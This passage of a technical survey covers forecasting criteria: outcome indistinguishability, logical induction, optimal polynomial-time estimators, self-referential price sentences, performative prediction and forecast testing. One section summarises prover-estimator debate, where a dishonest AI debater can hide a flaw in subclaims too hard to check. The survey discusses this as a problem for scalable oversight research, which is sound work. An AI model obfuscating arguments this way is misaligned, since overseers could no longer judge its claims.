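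With query access, the distinguisher can look up the forecast for the opposite claim. If it accepts true claims whose opposite also has a forecast of 60 percent, it accepts 100 of the 400 real outcomes (25 percent) and 30 percent of the simulated ones, a gap of 0.05. A trader can also see both prices, so she sells both claims in each of the 100 overpriced pairs and makes $20, again 5 cents for each of the 400 claims. Traders resemble distinguishers with query access in this respect, because a trader's formulas may use the price of any sentence.

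The trader can count her 20 cents as soon as the deductive process publishes that the digit cannot be both even and odd, even if nobody ever computes the digit, whereas a distinguisher needs to see outcomes. The trader can also exploit rare mistakes. If only one pair in every thousand claims were overpriced, the distinguisher's gap would be 0.0002, but the trader's profits would still grow without limit.

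Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns every relationship of this kind that is a linear inequality and that an efficient program can list. If exactly three of every seven claims in a sequence are true, but it is hard to tell which three, the seven prices eventually add up to about $3, even while individual prices rise and fall. Similarly, if one program's error message always implies that another program outputs 0, the price of the second claim will eventually be at least the price of the first, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. An outcome-indistinguishable predictor need not satisfy such constraints, except where breaking them would create a gap that its distinguishers can detect.

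### An undecidable sentence

Outcome indistinguishability does not apply to an undecidable sentence. The axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence, so there is no real outcome to compare with a simulated one. We could stipulate that the sentence has a truth value that nobody can discover, but then no algorithm could estimate the gap between a distinguisher's behavior on real and simulated outcomes, and a forecast of 1 percent would be as hard to fault as a forecast of 99 percent.

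Logical induction restricts the price of a sentence even if it is undecidable, because it values shares in every plausible world instead of waiting for an outcome. The limiting price of an undecidable sentence must lie strictly between 0 and 1 and be coherent with the limiting prices of related sentences. For example, if the axioms prove "A or B", the limiting prices of A and B must add up to at least $1, even if both are undecidable.

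The theorems about calibration and unbiasedness do not cover such sentences, so the criterion guarantees consistency there but offers no equivalent of accuracy.

### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) develops a standard that has features of both logical induction and outcome indistinguishability. It applies to mathematical questions with definite answers and requires the forecaster to be efficient.

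Kosoy begins with a bet on a car's number plate, 7614829. A friend says that the number is composite and offers odds of 10 to 1 against its being prime. You have all the information needed to work out the answer, but not enough time. By the prime number theorem, about 6 percent of numbers of this size are prime. The number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability by factors of 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 22 percent. At those odds you should take the bet, although you would lose, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

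In the formal version, the inputs x come from a distribution that depends on a size k, and every input has a yes-or-no answer. An estimator P is an efficient program that gives each input a probability that the answer is yes. P is optimal if no efficient program Q has an average squared error lower than P's by more than a negligible amount. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. An optimal estimator may therefore be wrong by a wide margin, as long as no efficient program does noticeably better.

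Kosoy also gives a second condition. For every efficient program S, the average of

(P(x) − answer)·S(x)

must be close to zero. This is the average loss of a bettor who buys S(x) shares at the price P(x). By the identity, when the stakes are at most one share, the condition is outcome indistinguishability for every efficient distinguisher, with a tolerance that shrinks as the inputs grow. Kosoy wrote four years before Dwork and colleagues and did not use their term.

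The two conditions are nearly equivalent, and Kosoy proves versions of this for estimators that receive a short string of extra information for each input size. We can see why from a bettor's profit. If she makes δ dollars per claim with stakes of at most one share, we can improve the forecasts by adding δ times her stake to each. The average squared error then changes by

−2δ² + δ²·(average of S²),

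which is a reduction of at least δ². If no efficient program can reduce the error by more than ε, no efficient bettor can make more than √ε per claim. For the 1,000 claims priced at 10 cents, δ is 0.03. Raising every forecast to 13 percent lowers the average squared error from 0.1140 to 0.1131, which is 0.03².

The argument resembles the proof that Dwork and colleagues' algorithm stops, since in both proofs each profitable bet provides a correction to the forecasts.

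Optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. They are approximately calibrated on any price interval that contains their estimates for a large enough share of the inputs. If two properties exclude each other, the sum of their estimators is an estimator for "one or the other". Estimates of 60 percent for two mutually exclusive claims would sum to 1.2, and reducing that sum to 1 would lower the squared error by at least 0.04 on every such input. With optimal estimators, such sums can therefore occur only on a vanishing share of inputs. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), there are hard yes-or-no questions for which the constant forecast of one half is optimal.

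The bettors in this standard may take longer than the forecaster, since S may run for any polynomial time, even if P uses less. Computing the forecasts in advance gives the bettor no advantage here, unlike in logical induction, because the questions and their answers do not depend on the estimator.

The difficulty is to show that an optimal estimator exists. Kosoy proves this in two cases, using a weaker notion of negligible error.

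- For any question at all, an optimal estimator exists if it may receive a short string of extra information for each input size. The string simply names the best program of limited length and running time, and nobody need know how to find it.
- If a program can generate typical inputs together with unbiased estimates of their answers, no further information is needed. The estimator generates a sample, runs every program up to a certain length on it, and selects the one with the smallest squared error. The length grows only logarithmically, so there are few enough programs to try.

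For example, it is easy to generate the product of two large primes along with the last digit of the smaller prime by choosing the primes first, but computing that digit from the product alone may be very hard. The estimator in the second case would learn whatever a short, fast program can compute about the digit and rely on frequencies for the rest.

Kosoy excludes sentences that may never be settled. Anyone can settle a bet on the primality of 7614829 within a time known in advance. A bet that there are no odd perfect numbers has no such deadline, and the bettors could accept a proof as settling it only if they were certain that the theory behind the proof is consistent. Kosoy doubts that any probability would be meaningful for a sentence known to be independent of the standard axioms of set theory, such as the continuum hypothesis. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the need for this certainty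 by fixing a deductive process and valuing bets according to what it publishes.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applies indistinguishability to claims about computations. The paper is about debate, a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer and divide the question into smaller and smaller subclaims until a person can check one of them.

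In earlier versions of debate, a dishonest debater could divide an easy question into subclaims that were very hard to check. An opponent might know that one of them was false and still be unable to find it. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, a prover, Alice, divides the question into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

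Like a bettor, Alice chooses where to bet and in which direction, and she benefits only if she can find a probability that is wrong. The proof uses Dwork and colleagues' outcome indistinguishability to show that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, with not much more computation than she uses. On average, she can't find a subclaim on which he is substantially wrong. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

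The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so Alice has to commit to a strategy before Bob does. A defensive forecaster has the same advantage, because the bettor announces her stakes before the forecaster chooses a price.

The main results cover questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that a checker with access to human judgement can verify in a limited time. Kosoy describes the questions in his second existence theorem, very roughly, as an average-case counterpart of such problems. Neither the main results nor Kosoy's theorem covers undecidable sentences.

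Small errors in Bob's probabilities can still matter when an argument has many steps. Suppose an argument depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true, and Bob gives each a probability of 95 percent. Each forecast is off by only 5 points. But if we treat the subclaims as independent, the probability that they all hold is 0.95^100, about 0.6 percent, so the argument as a whole looks almost certainly wrong.

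Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest Alice a win only if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by defining stability with conditional probabilities of subclaims instead of their individual probabilities. An honest Bob doesn't need stability to win on average against a false argument. If a true answer has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it because it can't distinguish those arguments from false ones.

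## Forecasts about one's own forecasts

An economist who publishes a forecast of share prices has to account for the forecast's effect on those prices, because investors may trade on it. A reasoner who keeps her forecasts private has a similar problem when she plans ahead, because her actions tomorrow will depend on her beliefs tomorrow, and she has to predict both. A logical inductor also has to predict its own forecasts, because it prices claims about the output of every program, and its own prices are the output of a program.

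Garrabrant and colleagues describe a price in the formal language by describing the program that computes it, so they don't need to add a special symbol for belief. By the diagonal lemma, which comes from Gödel's work, for any property that a formula can express, there is a sentence that the axioms prove equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has the property, so a sentence can describe its own price.

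### A sentence about its own price

Let X_n be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". The table shows what a trader would gain from one share of X_n at various prices on day n.

| Price on day n | X_n is | Gain from buying | Gain from selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | true | $0.70 | −$0.70 |
| $0.499 | true | $0.501 | −$0.501 |
| $0.50 | false | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
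| $0.70 | false | −$0.70 | $0.70 |

Every price is wrong by at least 50 cents, as it is against Dawid's adversary. MarketMaker could not stop the jumping bettor, because its adjustment rule would raise every price below 50 cents to $1 and lower every price of 50 cents or more to $0, leaving no price unchanged.

Now suppose the only trader buys 10(0.5 − p) shares at price p, up to one share either way. This trader doesn't trade at 50 cents, so MarketMaker can use that price, which makes X_n false. A second trader who sells a twentieth of a share every day, whatever the price, doesn't profit from this, because her order moves the price. The two stakes now cancel at 49.5 cents, where X_n is true, and she loses about 2.5 cents. If she buys a twentieth of a share instead, the stakes cancel at 50.5 cents, where X_n is false, and she again loses about 2.5 cents.

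With many traders, the price falls just above or just below 50 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably predict which. Recurring unbiasedness rules out, for example, a price that is always below 50 cents on odd days and above it on even days. A trader could make about 50 cents a day from that pattern by buying on odd days and selling on even days, without reacting to the price.

Thresholds other than 50 cents work the same way. If the sentence is "my price on day n is below 80 cents", a buyer at about 80 cents gains 20 cents when the sentence is true and loses 80 cents when it is false. She breaks even when the sentence is true on four days out of five, and the share of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80 percent infinitely often.

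Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner and asks what probability you give to the claim "You will give this claim a probability below 80 percent at 10 o'clock tomorrow." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80 percent and makes it false. If you become confident that it is false, your probability drops below 80 percent and makes it true. Your probability ends up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

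### The paradox resistance theorem

Let p be a rational number strictly between 0 and 1. For each n, let X_n be a sentence that the axioms prove equivalent to "the price of X_n on day n is below p". By the paradox resistance theorem, the price of X_n on day n converges to p as n grows in any logical inductor.

Suppose instead that the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days. On day n, let the weight w_n be 0 when the price is p or more, and let it rise steadily to 1 as the price falls to p − 1/n. A trader buys w_n shares of X_n. She buys only when the price is below p, which is exactly when X_n is true, so every share she buys will pay a dollar. Once 1/n is smaller than ε, she buys a whole share on each day when the price is below p − ε and gains at least 1 − p. The deductive process eventually settles every X_n, because the axioms are enough to prove what the market's program outputs.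 She can therefore limit her risk by waiting for old shares to settle before buying new ones, and she exploits the market. If the price is above p + ε infinitely often, a trader exploits the market in the same way by selling X_n when its price is above p, since X_n is then false.

Garrabrant and colleagues' proof uses a version of provability induction for combinations of claims, which implies that since w_n × (1 − truth of X_n) is always zero, w_n × (1 − price of X_n) must tend to zero.

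The same argument works if the weight w_n reaches 1 at p − 1/2^n instead of p − 1/n. The price tends to p, so 1 − price does not tend to zero, and w_n must. From some day on, w_n is below 1, so the price is above p − 1/2^n. The selling trader bounds the price from above. On day 20, 1/2^n of a dollar is about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

### Pricing claims about today's prices

The introspection theorem covers claims of the form "the price of A_n on day n is between a and b", where A_n is any efficiently listed sequence of sentences. It uses a margin δ_n, which may shrink to zero as n grows. If the price of A_n is inside the range by more than the margin, the price of the claim tends to $1, and if it is outside by more than the margin, the price of the claim tends to 0. The bounds a and b may change from day to day and depend on prices. For example, with a range of 60 to 80 cents and a margin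 of 1 cent, the claim's price on late days is close to $1 if A_n is priced between 61 and 79 cents, and close to 0 if A_n is priced below 59 cents or above 81 cents.

| Price of A_n | The claim is | Price of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | true | close to $1 |
| $0.605 | true | no guarantee |
| $0.595 | false | no guarantee |
| $0.50 | false | close to 0 |

The paradoxical sentences show that the theorem would be false without the margin. The axioms prove that X_n is equivalent to the claim that its price is below 50 cents, so the price of this claim tends to 50 cents, as the price of X_n does. If the price of X_n is 49.9999 cents, the claim is true, but the market does not give it a price near $1.

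On any particular day, though, the market may not yet have learned how a sentence about a price relates to the price itself.

### Pricing claims about later prices

A market can also estimate its own later prices. It computes the expected value of a later price as an average, using today's prices of claims such as "that price will be above 30 cents". On day n, the market has both a price for claim n and an expected value for that claim's price on a later day f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the difference between the two tends to zero as n grows, for any such f that is not too hard to compute.

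For example, suppose the market gives a 25 percent chance that a computation will finish by the later day and prove the claim, raising the claim's price to $1, and that otherwise the price will be 40 cents. The expected later price is 0.25 × $1 + 0.75 × $0.40 = $0.55, so the price today should be about 55 cents. If the market kept pricing such claims at 45 cents, a trader could buy them and resell them later for an average profit of 10 cents each.

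Garrabrant and colleagues call a stronger result self-trust. Roughly, if the market learned that its later price for a claim would be above p, it would now give the claim a probability of at least p. To state this precisely, let w be a weight that is 0 if the later price is p or less and rises steadily to 1 as the later price reaches p + δ. Then, apart from an error that tends to zero,

expected value of (w × truth of the claim) ≥ p × expected value of w.

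Suppose a claim costs 20 cents today, and the market's expected value of w is 0.1 for p = 0.95, which means about a 10 percent chance that the price will rise above 95 cents. By the theorem, at least 9.5 of today's 20 cents come from cases in which the price rises above 95 cents and the claim is true.

The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. Consider the claim "this claim's price on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, the claim is false, so today's price for "the claim is true and its later price is at least 50 cents" tends to 0. But the market assigns about a 50 percent chance to the later price being at least 50 cents, so a sharp version of the theorem would require today's price to be at least about 25 cents.

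The weighted version avoids this problem. If p is 0.49 and δ is 0.005, the weight is almost certain to be 1, because the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents. The theorem then requires the claim's price to be at least about 49 cents, and it is about 50 cents.

### What Gödel's theorems forbid

Gödel proved that a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Such a theory therefore can't prove the general principle that everything it proves is true. One instance of this principle is "if the axioms prove that 1+1=3, then 1+1=3". Since the axioms refute 1+1=3, a theory that proved this instance could also prove that its axioms never prove 1+1=3, and so that they are consistent.

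A logical inductor does not get around this result, because a price near $1 is not a proof. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If the axioms are consistent, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1. Each of these claims can be proved by checking all proofs up to that length, so provability induction applies. But the general claim that the axioms are consistent is independent of them, so its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1.

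Garrabrant and colleagues concede that any method that assumes a theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction would do as well on the finite claims. But a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists a sequence of inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "theory n is inconsistent" tends to $1, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by day n.

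If a program never halts but the axioms can't prove this, the limiting price of "it halts" is above 0, while the price on day n of "it halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 for every computable f.

If the theory is sound, its axioms neither prove nor refute Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to "the axioms do not prove this sentence". The axioms do settle every X_n, because computing the price shows whether X_n is true, so X_n is hard to forecast only on day n.

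### Sentences that make themselves true

Now let Y_n be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is at least 50 cents".

| Price on day n | Y_n is | Profitable trade | Gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | false | sell | $0.01 |
| $0.30 | false | sell | $0.30 |
| $0.50 | true | buy | $0.50 |
| $0.70 | true | buy | $0.30 |
| $0.99 | true | buy | $0.01 |

The gain shrinks to zero as the price of Y_n approaches $0 or $1. If the price tends to $0, the market is correctly pricing a sequence of false claims, and if it tends to $1, a sequence of true ones. In either case, no trader can exploit the market as long as the price approaches its limit quickly enough.

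The limit a market reaches depends on how it finds its prices. Suppose its only trader buys 10(p − 0.5) shares at price p, buying or selling at most one share. The adjustment rule moves the price from 51 cents to 61 cents and then to $1, and from 49 cents to 39 cents and then to 0. A price of exactly 50 cents also stays the same, because the trader doesn't trade, but the rule increases any small deviation from it.

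In the online thread *logical inductors in multistable situations*, one person asks whether the criterion picks out one of several such prices. The answer given is that it does not, and that different logical inductors will give different prices. For LIA, the price depends on how much weight each trader's program gets, and those weights have nothing to do with the sentence. The questioner also describes a quantity defined to equal the market's expected value for it. Any value between 0 and 1 then fits, and no trader can make money by betting against it.

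### When people react to the forecast

Social forecasts can also defeat or fulfil themselves. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is at least one half, a high forecast prevents the jam and a low one causes it. In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money.

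The original definition of outcome indistinguishability assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes, and Dwork and colleagues' algorithm can fail when they do. Suppose we run it on the traffic example, where the outcome is 1 if there is a jam, and collect new data after each update. The distinguisher accepts if there is a jam.

| Updates | Forecast | Real frequency of jams | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
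| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0 | −0.625 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 1 | 0.688 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0 | −0.656 |

The forecasts eventually alternate between about one third and two thirds, so the gap stays at about two thirds and the algorithm never stops.

Defensive forecasting doesn't need this assumption, because its guarantees hold even when the outcome depends on the forecast. But the forecaster has to learn the outcome after every forecast, and a hospital may prefer a fixed rule that it can apply to new patients.

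*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to get such a rule, using an efficient method for finding forecasts that influence outcomes and still match them on average. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, had used fixed-point theorems to prove that such forecasts exist.

In his model, each person has features x, such as age and smoking history, which come from a fixed distribution. The forecaster announces p, and the outcome y depends on x and p in any way at all, including by jumping at a threshold. The forecaster does not know this dependence and can only publish forecasts and observe what happens. The model assumes that:

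- outcomes lie in a bounded range;
- a forecast may change the outcome but not the person's features;
- each person's outcome depends only on her own features and forecast.

The rule must keep the average of c(x, p)·(y − p) within ε of zero for every test c in a chosen class. For yes-or-no outcomes, this condition is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability in a setting where the real outcomes depend on the forecasts.

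1. Run a defensive forecaster on n people, one after another, and record each outcome.
2. Save the n rules it used, one for each round. Each rule turns any person's features into a forecast.
3. For each new person, choose one of the saved rules at random and apply it.

If there are N tests with values between −1 and 1, all continuous in p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

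√(N/n) + 4√((ln N + ln(1/δ))/n).

With 25 tests, a million people and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.016. The 1/√n rate is the best possible even when forecasts don't affect outcomes.

### Valid forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass every continuous test and still be nearly useless. His example has no features. If the forecast p is at most one half, the outcome is 1 with probability p + 0.01. If p is higher, the probability is p − 0.01.

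| Forecast | Chance that the outcome is 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 26% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 74% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

No single forecast equals the chance it produces. But suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.5 and a number very slightly higher. The chance is 51 percent when the forecast is 0.5 and about 49 percent when it is the higher number, so the forecasts are right on average. A continuous test gives the two forecasts almost the same weight, so their errors nearly cancel. A test whose weight jumps between the two forecasts detects errors of 1 percentage point in opposite directions.

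These forecasts have an average squared error of about 0.25, the highest of any rule in this example, and explain none of the variation in outcomes. But a forecaster who always announced 0, or always announced 1, would almost always be right.

The outcomes look like tosses of a fair coin, for which the best forecast is one half, so anyone who checks the data would find no reason to change the forecasts. Perdomo proves that forecasts passing suitable tests are performatively stable, which means that no rival rule in the chosen class has a noticeably lower squared error on the outcomes that the published forecasts produced. But a rival rule would have produced different outcomes if published. Calibration guarantees stability, but it does not guarantee that a rule is performatively optimal, which means that its error on its own outcomes is at least as low as every rival's error on the outcomes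 that rival would have produced.

Minimising squared error isn't always the right goal either. If the outcome in the example is heart disease, a forecast of 0 leaves 1 percent of people ill and a forecast of 1 leaves 99 percent ill, yet both have a squared error of 0.01. Perdomo argues that forecasters should also consider which outcomes they want to bring about, for example by including the disease itself in the loss.

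In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) instead have the learner build a model of how outcomes respond to each possible decision, and distinguishers compare the model's outcomes with real ones. The learner can use this model to estimate a decision's effect before anyone tries it, and so can find performatively optimal rules. The method covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a finite list of decisions.

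## When the world is too complex to model: what unexploitable forecasts are worth

Many results about learning assume the realizable setting, in which the learner's list of hypotheses includes a true description of its environment. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) considers this assumption often unrealistic because it requires the environment to be simpler than the learner. A forecaster who consults a list of hypotheses needs more computing time than any hypothesis on it. Her list therefore cannot include a complete description of a world that contains her or other reasoners like her, because such a world is at least as hard to compute as she is.

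### A forecaster without the truth on her list

A Bayesian forecaster starts by giving each hypothesis a probability. After every outcome, she multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis had given to the outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the outcomes come from one of her hypotheses, her forecasts converge to those of that hypothesis, and she can then rely on its long-range forecasts too.

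Suppose instead that bits arrive in pairs, that the second bit always repeats the first, and that 90 percent of the pairs are ones. The forecaster starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses.

- Copying: the first bit of each pair is a fair coin toss, and the second repeats it.
- No copying: every bit is 1 with probability 90 percent, independently of the others.

Each hypothesis is partly right. After 200 pairs, 180 of them pairs of ones, she considers "no copying" about 5,400 times as probable as "copying". So when the first bit of a pair is 0, she gives the second bit about a 90 percent chance of being 1, although it is certain to be 0. More data makes her more confident in "no copying", even though it is wrong about the second bit.

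A third hypothesis that combined copying with the 90 percent frequency would solve the problem. But if the process that generates the first bits is too complex for any hypothesis on her list to describe, every hypothesis that includes copying is wrong about those bits and may lose to one that ignores copying.

Other methods drop the assumption and guarantee, for any sequence of outcomes, that the forecaster eventually does about as well as the best hypothesis on her list. Here that hypothesis is "no copying", so she can meet the guarantee without learning the rule. Kosoy adds that such guarantees usually cover only short-term forecasts.

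### Traders who know one thing

A trader can bet on copying without predicting the first bits. Suppose a share in "the second bit is 1" always costs 90 cents. She sells a share when the first bit is 0 and buys one when it is 1. She gains 90 cents on the tenth of pairs that start with 0 and 10 cents on the rest, an average of 18 cents a pair. If she can't exploit a market, its prices must come to follow the copying rule, however complicated the first bits are.

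A logical inductor doesn't need any prior understanding of its subject. If we numbered the sentences of arithmetic arbitrarily, so that the deductive process published only lists of the form "#92305 or #19666 is true; #8517 is false", the market would still develop accurate prices. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest letting some of the numbers stand for bits in a webcam image, so that one market learns about observations and mathematics together.

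### Dominating the universal semimeasure

We could try to keep the realizability assumption by putting every computable hypothesis on the list, as Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction does. The theory uses a computer that can run any program and gives it an endless series of fair coin tosses as its program. For a finite string of bits σ, let M(σ) be the probability that the output begins with σ. The function M is a universal semimeasure. It is only a semimeasure because a program may print σ and then nothing more, so M(σ0) + M(σ1) may be less than M(σ).

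M dominates every computable probability distribution μ, meaning that for each μ there is a positive constant c such that M(σ) ≥ c·μ(σ) for every string σ. If we penalise a forecaster by ln(1/q) each time she gives probability q to what happens, the total penalty for M exceeds the penalty for μ by at most ln(1/c), however long the sequence is. If c is 1/1,000, the excess is at most about 6.9.

No program can compute M. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices of a logical inductor dominate it. They add to the language an endless list of yes-or-no symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the axioms say nothing. If P_∞(σ) is the limiting price of the sentence "the first symbols match σ", there is a positive constant C such that

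P_∞(σ) > C·M(σ)

for every σ.

M does not dominate P_∞ in return. If the sentences of arithmetic are numbered, each complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic corresponds to a bit sequence whose nth bit is the truth value of the nth sentence in that extension. The limiting prices give the set of all such sequences a positive probability, but M gives it zero, since otherwise running random programs would have a positive chance of printing one of them, which is impossible.

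This difference also explains why conditioning M on the axioms one at a time doesn't give us a good reasoner about arithmetic. The probability that M gives to the first n axioms tends to zero, so the conditional probabilities may not be well behaved. In a logical inductor, the probability of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these ratios form a logical inductor for the axioms together with B.

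Domination is a strong result about the limiting prices, but no reasoner ever has them.

### Incomplete models

Kosoy's paper generalizes the idea of knowing one regularity into a theorem. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over sequences of observations, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it. The copying rule is an incomplete model containing every distribution in which the second bit of each pair repeats the first.

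Another example is a sensor that reports 0, 1 or 2 but replaces 30 percent of its readings with a value chosen uniformly at random from those three. Each value then has at least a 10 percent chance of appearing, whatever the sensor measures. The model contains every distribution with this property.

Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. This holds even if nature chooses the distribution adversarially within those models, in response to the forecasts.

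The proof uses a market. If the forecast gives the sensor only a 4 percent chance of showing 2, a gambler can pay 4 cents for a share worth at least 10 cents on average under every distribution in the model. A similar bet exists whenever the forecast lies outside a model. As in logical induction, the forecaster sets prices at which each gambler can make only a limited amount, so the forecasts must approach every true model.

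Convergence here means that the forecast gives almost the same expected values as some distribution in the model, for every quantity that varies gradually with the observations. Before applying the theorem, we must choose how quickly later observations lose importance, which determines how far ahead the forecasts must be reliable.

The assumption is much weaker than realizability, since the list has to contain something true about the world but not the whole truth. But the theorem ignores computing limits, so it doesn't show that a bounded reasoner could make such forecasts. *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017) extends the market construction to other kinds of outcomes, such as sequences of real numbers, and also ignores computing limits.

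### Passing tests without knowledge

All these methods derive forecasts from bets against them, which leads to an objection.

1. Passing a test is evidence of knowledge only if forecasters without that knowledge would usually fail it.
2. A defensive forecaster passes every continuous test on her list, whatever the outcomes are.
3. She needs no knowledge of the future to do this, because she only chooses forecasts that offset her past errors.
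4. Her success is therefore no evidence that she knows anything about the future.

Perdomo and Recht stress the third point themselves. We can compute the average of the past bits whether or not those bits help predict the next one, and we can't determine from any statistic of them whether they do.

They also give an extreme example, in which a forecaster must name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature is at or below it on 90 percent of days. If temperatures are always above −60°C and never above 60°C, she can announce 60 whenever her success rate so far is 90 percent or less, and −60 otherwise. She is certain to be right when she announces 60 and wrong when she announces −60. She needs no temperature readings to do this, and after 1,001 days her success rate is within 0.09 percentage points of 90 percent.

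The trick fails if we also require a 90 percent success rate among days with the same forecast, because her rate is 100 percent when she announces 60 and zero when she announces −60. Adding tests generally makes it harder to pass without useful forecasts. To avoid being exploited by the trader who bets on copying, a forecaster has to predict that the second bit will repeat the first, as someone who knew the rule would.

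The logical induction criterion covers every efficient trader, including one for each pattern that an efficient program can detect and profit from at limited risk. A market that satisfies the criterion eventually uses all these patterns. The objection is therefore weak against this criterion, though it is strong against a short list of tests.

The logical induction criterion still doesn't limit how long forecasts can take to become reliable. A past record also can't show that a pattern will continue, although a Bayesian forecaster has the same problem if the truth may not be among her hypotheses.

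### Tests that an uninformed forecaster fails

By Sandroni's theorem, an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that rarely fails an informed one. The theorem assumes that the test reaches a verdict in finite time, so one way to avoid it is to allow tests that may never reach a verdict.

Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* describes such a test, using the colours of swans. The forecaster announces probabilities for the whole future. The tester finds a number n such that, by those probabilities, there is less than a 5 percent chance that the first n swans are white and a later one is black. She fails the forecaster if this happens. If the forecaster says that each swan is white with probability 99 percent, independently of the others, n is 299. A forecaster who gives the true probabilities fails less than 5 percent of the time. But an ignorant forecaster who chooses at random from a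 finite list of forecasts is certain to fail if enough white swans appear and then a black one. However, as long as every swan is white, the tester can never declare a pass.

Another way is to limit the forecaster's computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) gives a quick test that an uninformed forecaster can be sure of passing only if she can solve very hard computational problems.

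An earlier version of the paper, Fortnow and Vohra (2006), includes a simple test based on factoring. The tester reads the sequence of bits as a number followed by a list of its possible prime factors. She fails the forecaster only if the list is correct and the forecaster, having seen the number, gave the list a probability below ε. A forecaster who uses the true probabilities fails with probability less than ε.

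The number plate in Kosoy's bet, 7614829, has the prime factors 28099 and 271, which take 24 bits to write in binary. A forecaster who gives every bit a probability of one half gives the correct list of factors a probability of about 1 in 17 million, so she fails.

A forecaster who can pass this test on every sequence can factor every number. If we sampled the bits after the number from her forecasts, we would get the right factors with probability at least ε. After a few times 1/ε attempts, we would almost certainly have found them, and we could check them by multiplying and testing for primality. Nobody knows an efficient method for factoring large numbers, and much of cryptography depends on there being none. Nature can still produce such a sequence easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them.

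Fortnow and Vohra also prove that for any limit on the forecaster's running time, there is a somewhat slower test and a single sequence of outcomes on which all forecasters within that limit eventually fail. Their proof applies Dawid's adversary to all these forecasters in turn, always choosing an outcome that one of them gave a probability of at most one half. They conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasting algorithms.

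A logical inductor has the opposite advantage, because it takes longer to run than any trader it has to withstand. It may still fail the factoring test, because the tester examines the forecasts after the factors have appeared, whereas a trader has to bet beforehand. By Ville's result, some bettor multiplies her capital more than twentyfold whenever a forecaster fails this test with ε = 0.05, but she has to know the factors to place the right bets. If no efficient program can find them, the criterion doesn't require the market to predict them. Once the larger factor has appeared, though, a trader can find the smaller one by division, so the market must learn to predict it.

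A weaker tester can therefore catch a stronger forecaster's errors when answers are easier to check than to find. A forecaster who passes the factoring test on every sequence can factor the numbers, even if she knows nothing about how nature chooses them.

### From prices to decisions

Good forecasts don't determine what to do, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't use its resources efficiently or decide what to think about. They speculate that a program with limited resources could consult a partly trained logical inductor to learn which mathematical facts are related to its question. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no effective estimates of the computation needed for various tasks.

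An agent that chooses the action with the highest expected reward, according to the market's conditional probabilities, could avoid a good action forever. If it never takes the action, the prices of "I take it" and "I take it and get the reward" both tend to zero. The ratio between them, which is the conditional probability of the reward, could be 1 percent or 99 percent without any trader being able to profit, so nothing corrects it if it is too low.

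When a deterministic agent considers an action that its program will not choose, it has to reason from a false assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly reply that there would be non-modular elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, anything follows from its being false.

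### Agents that test promises

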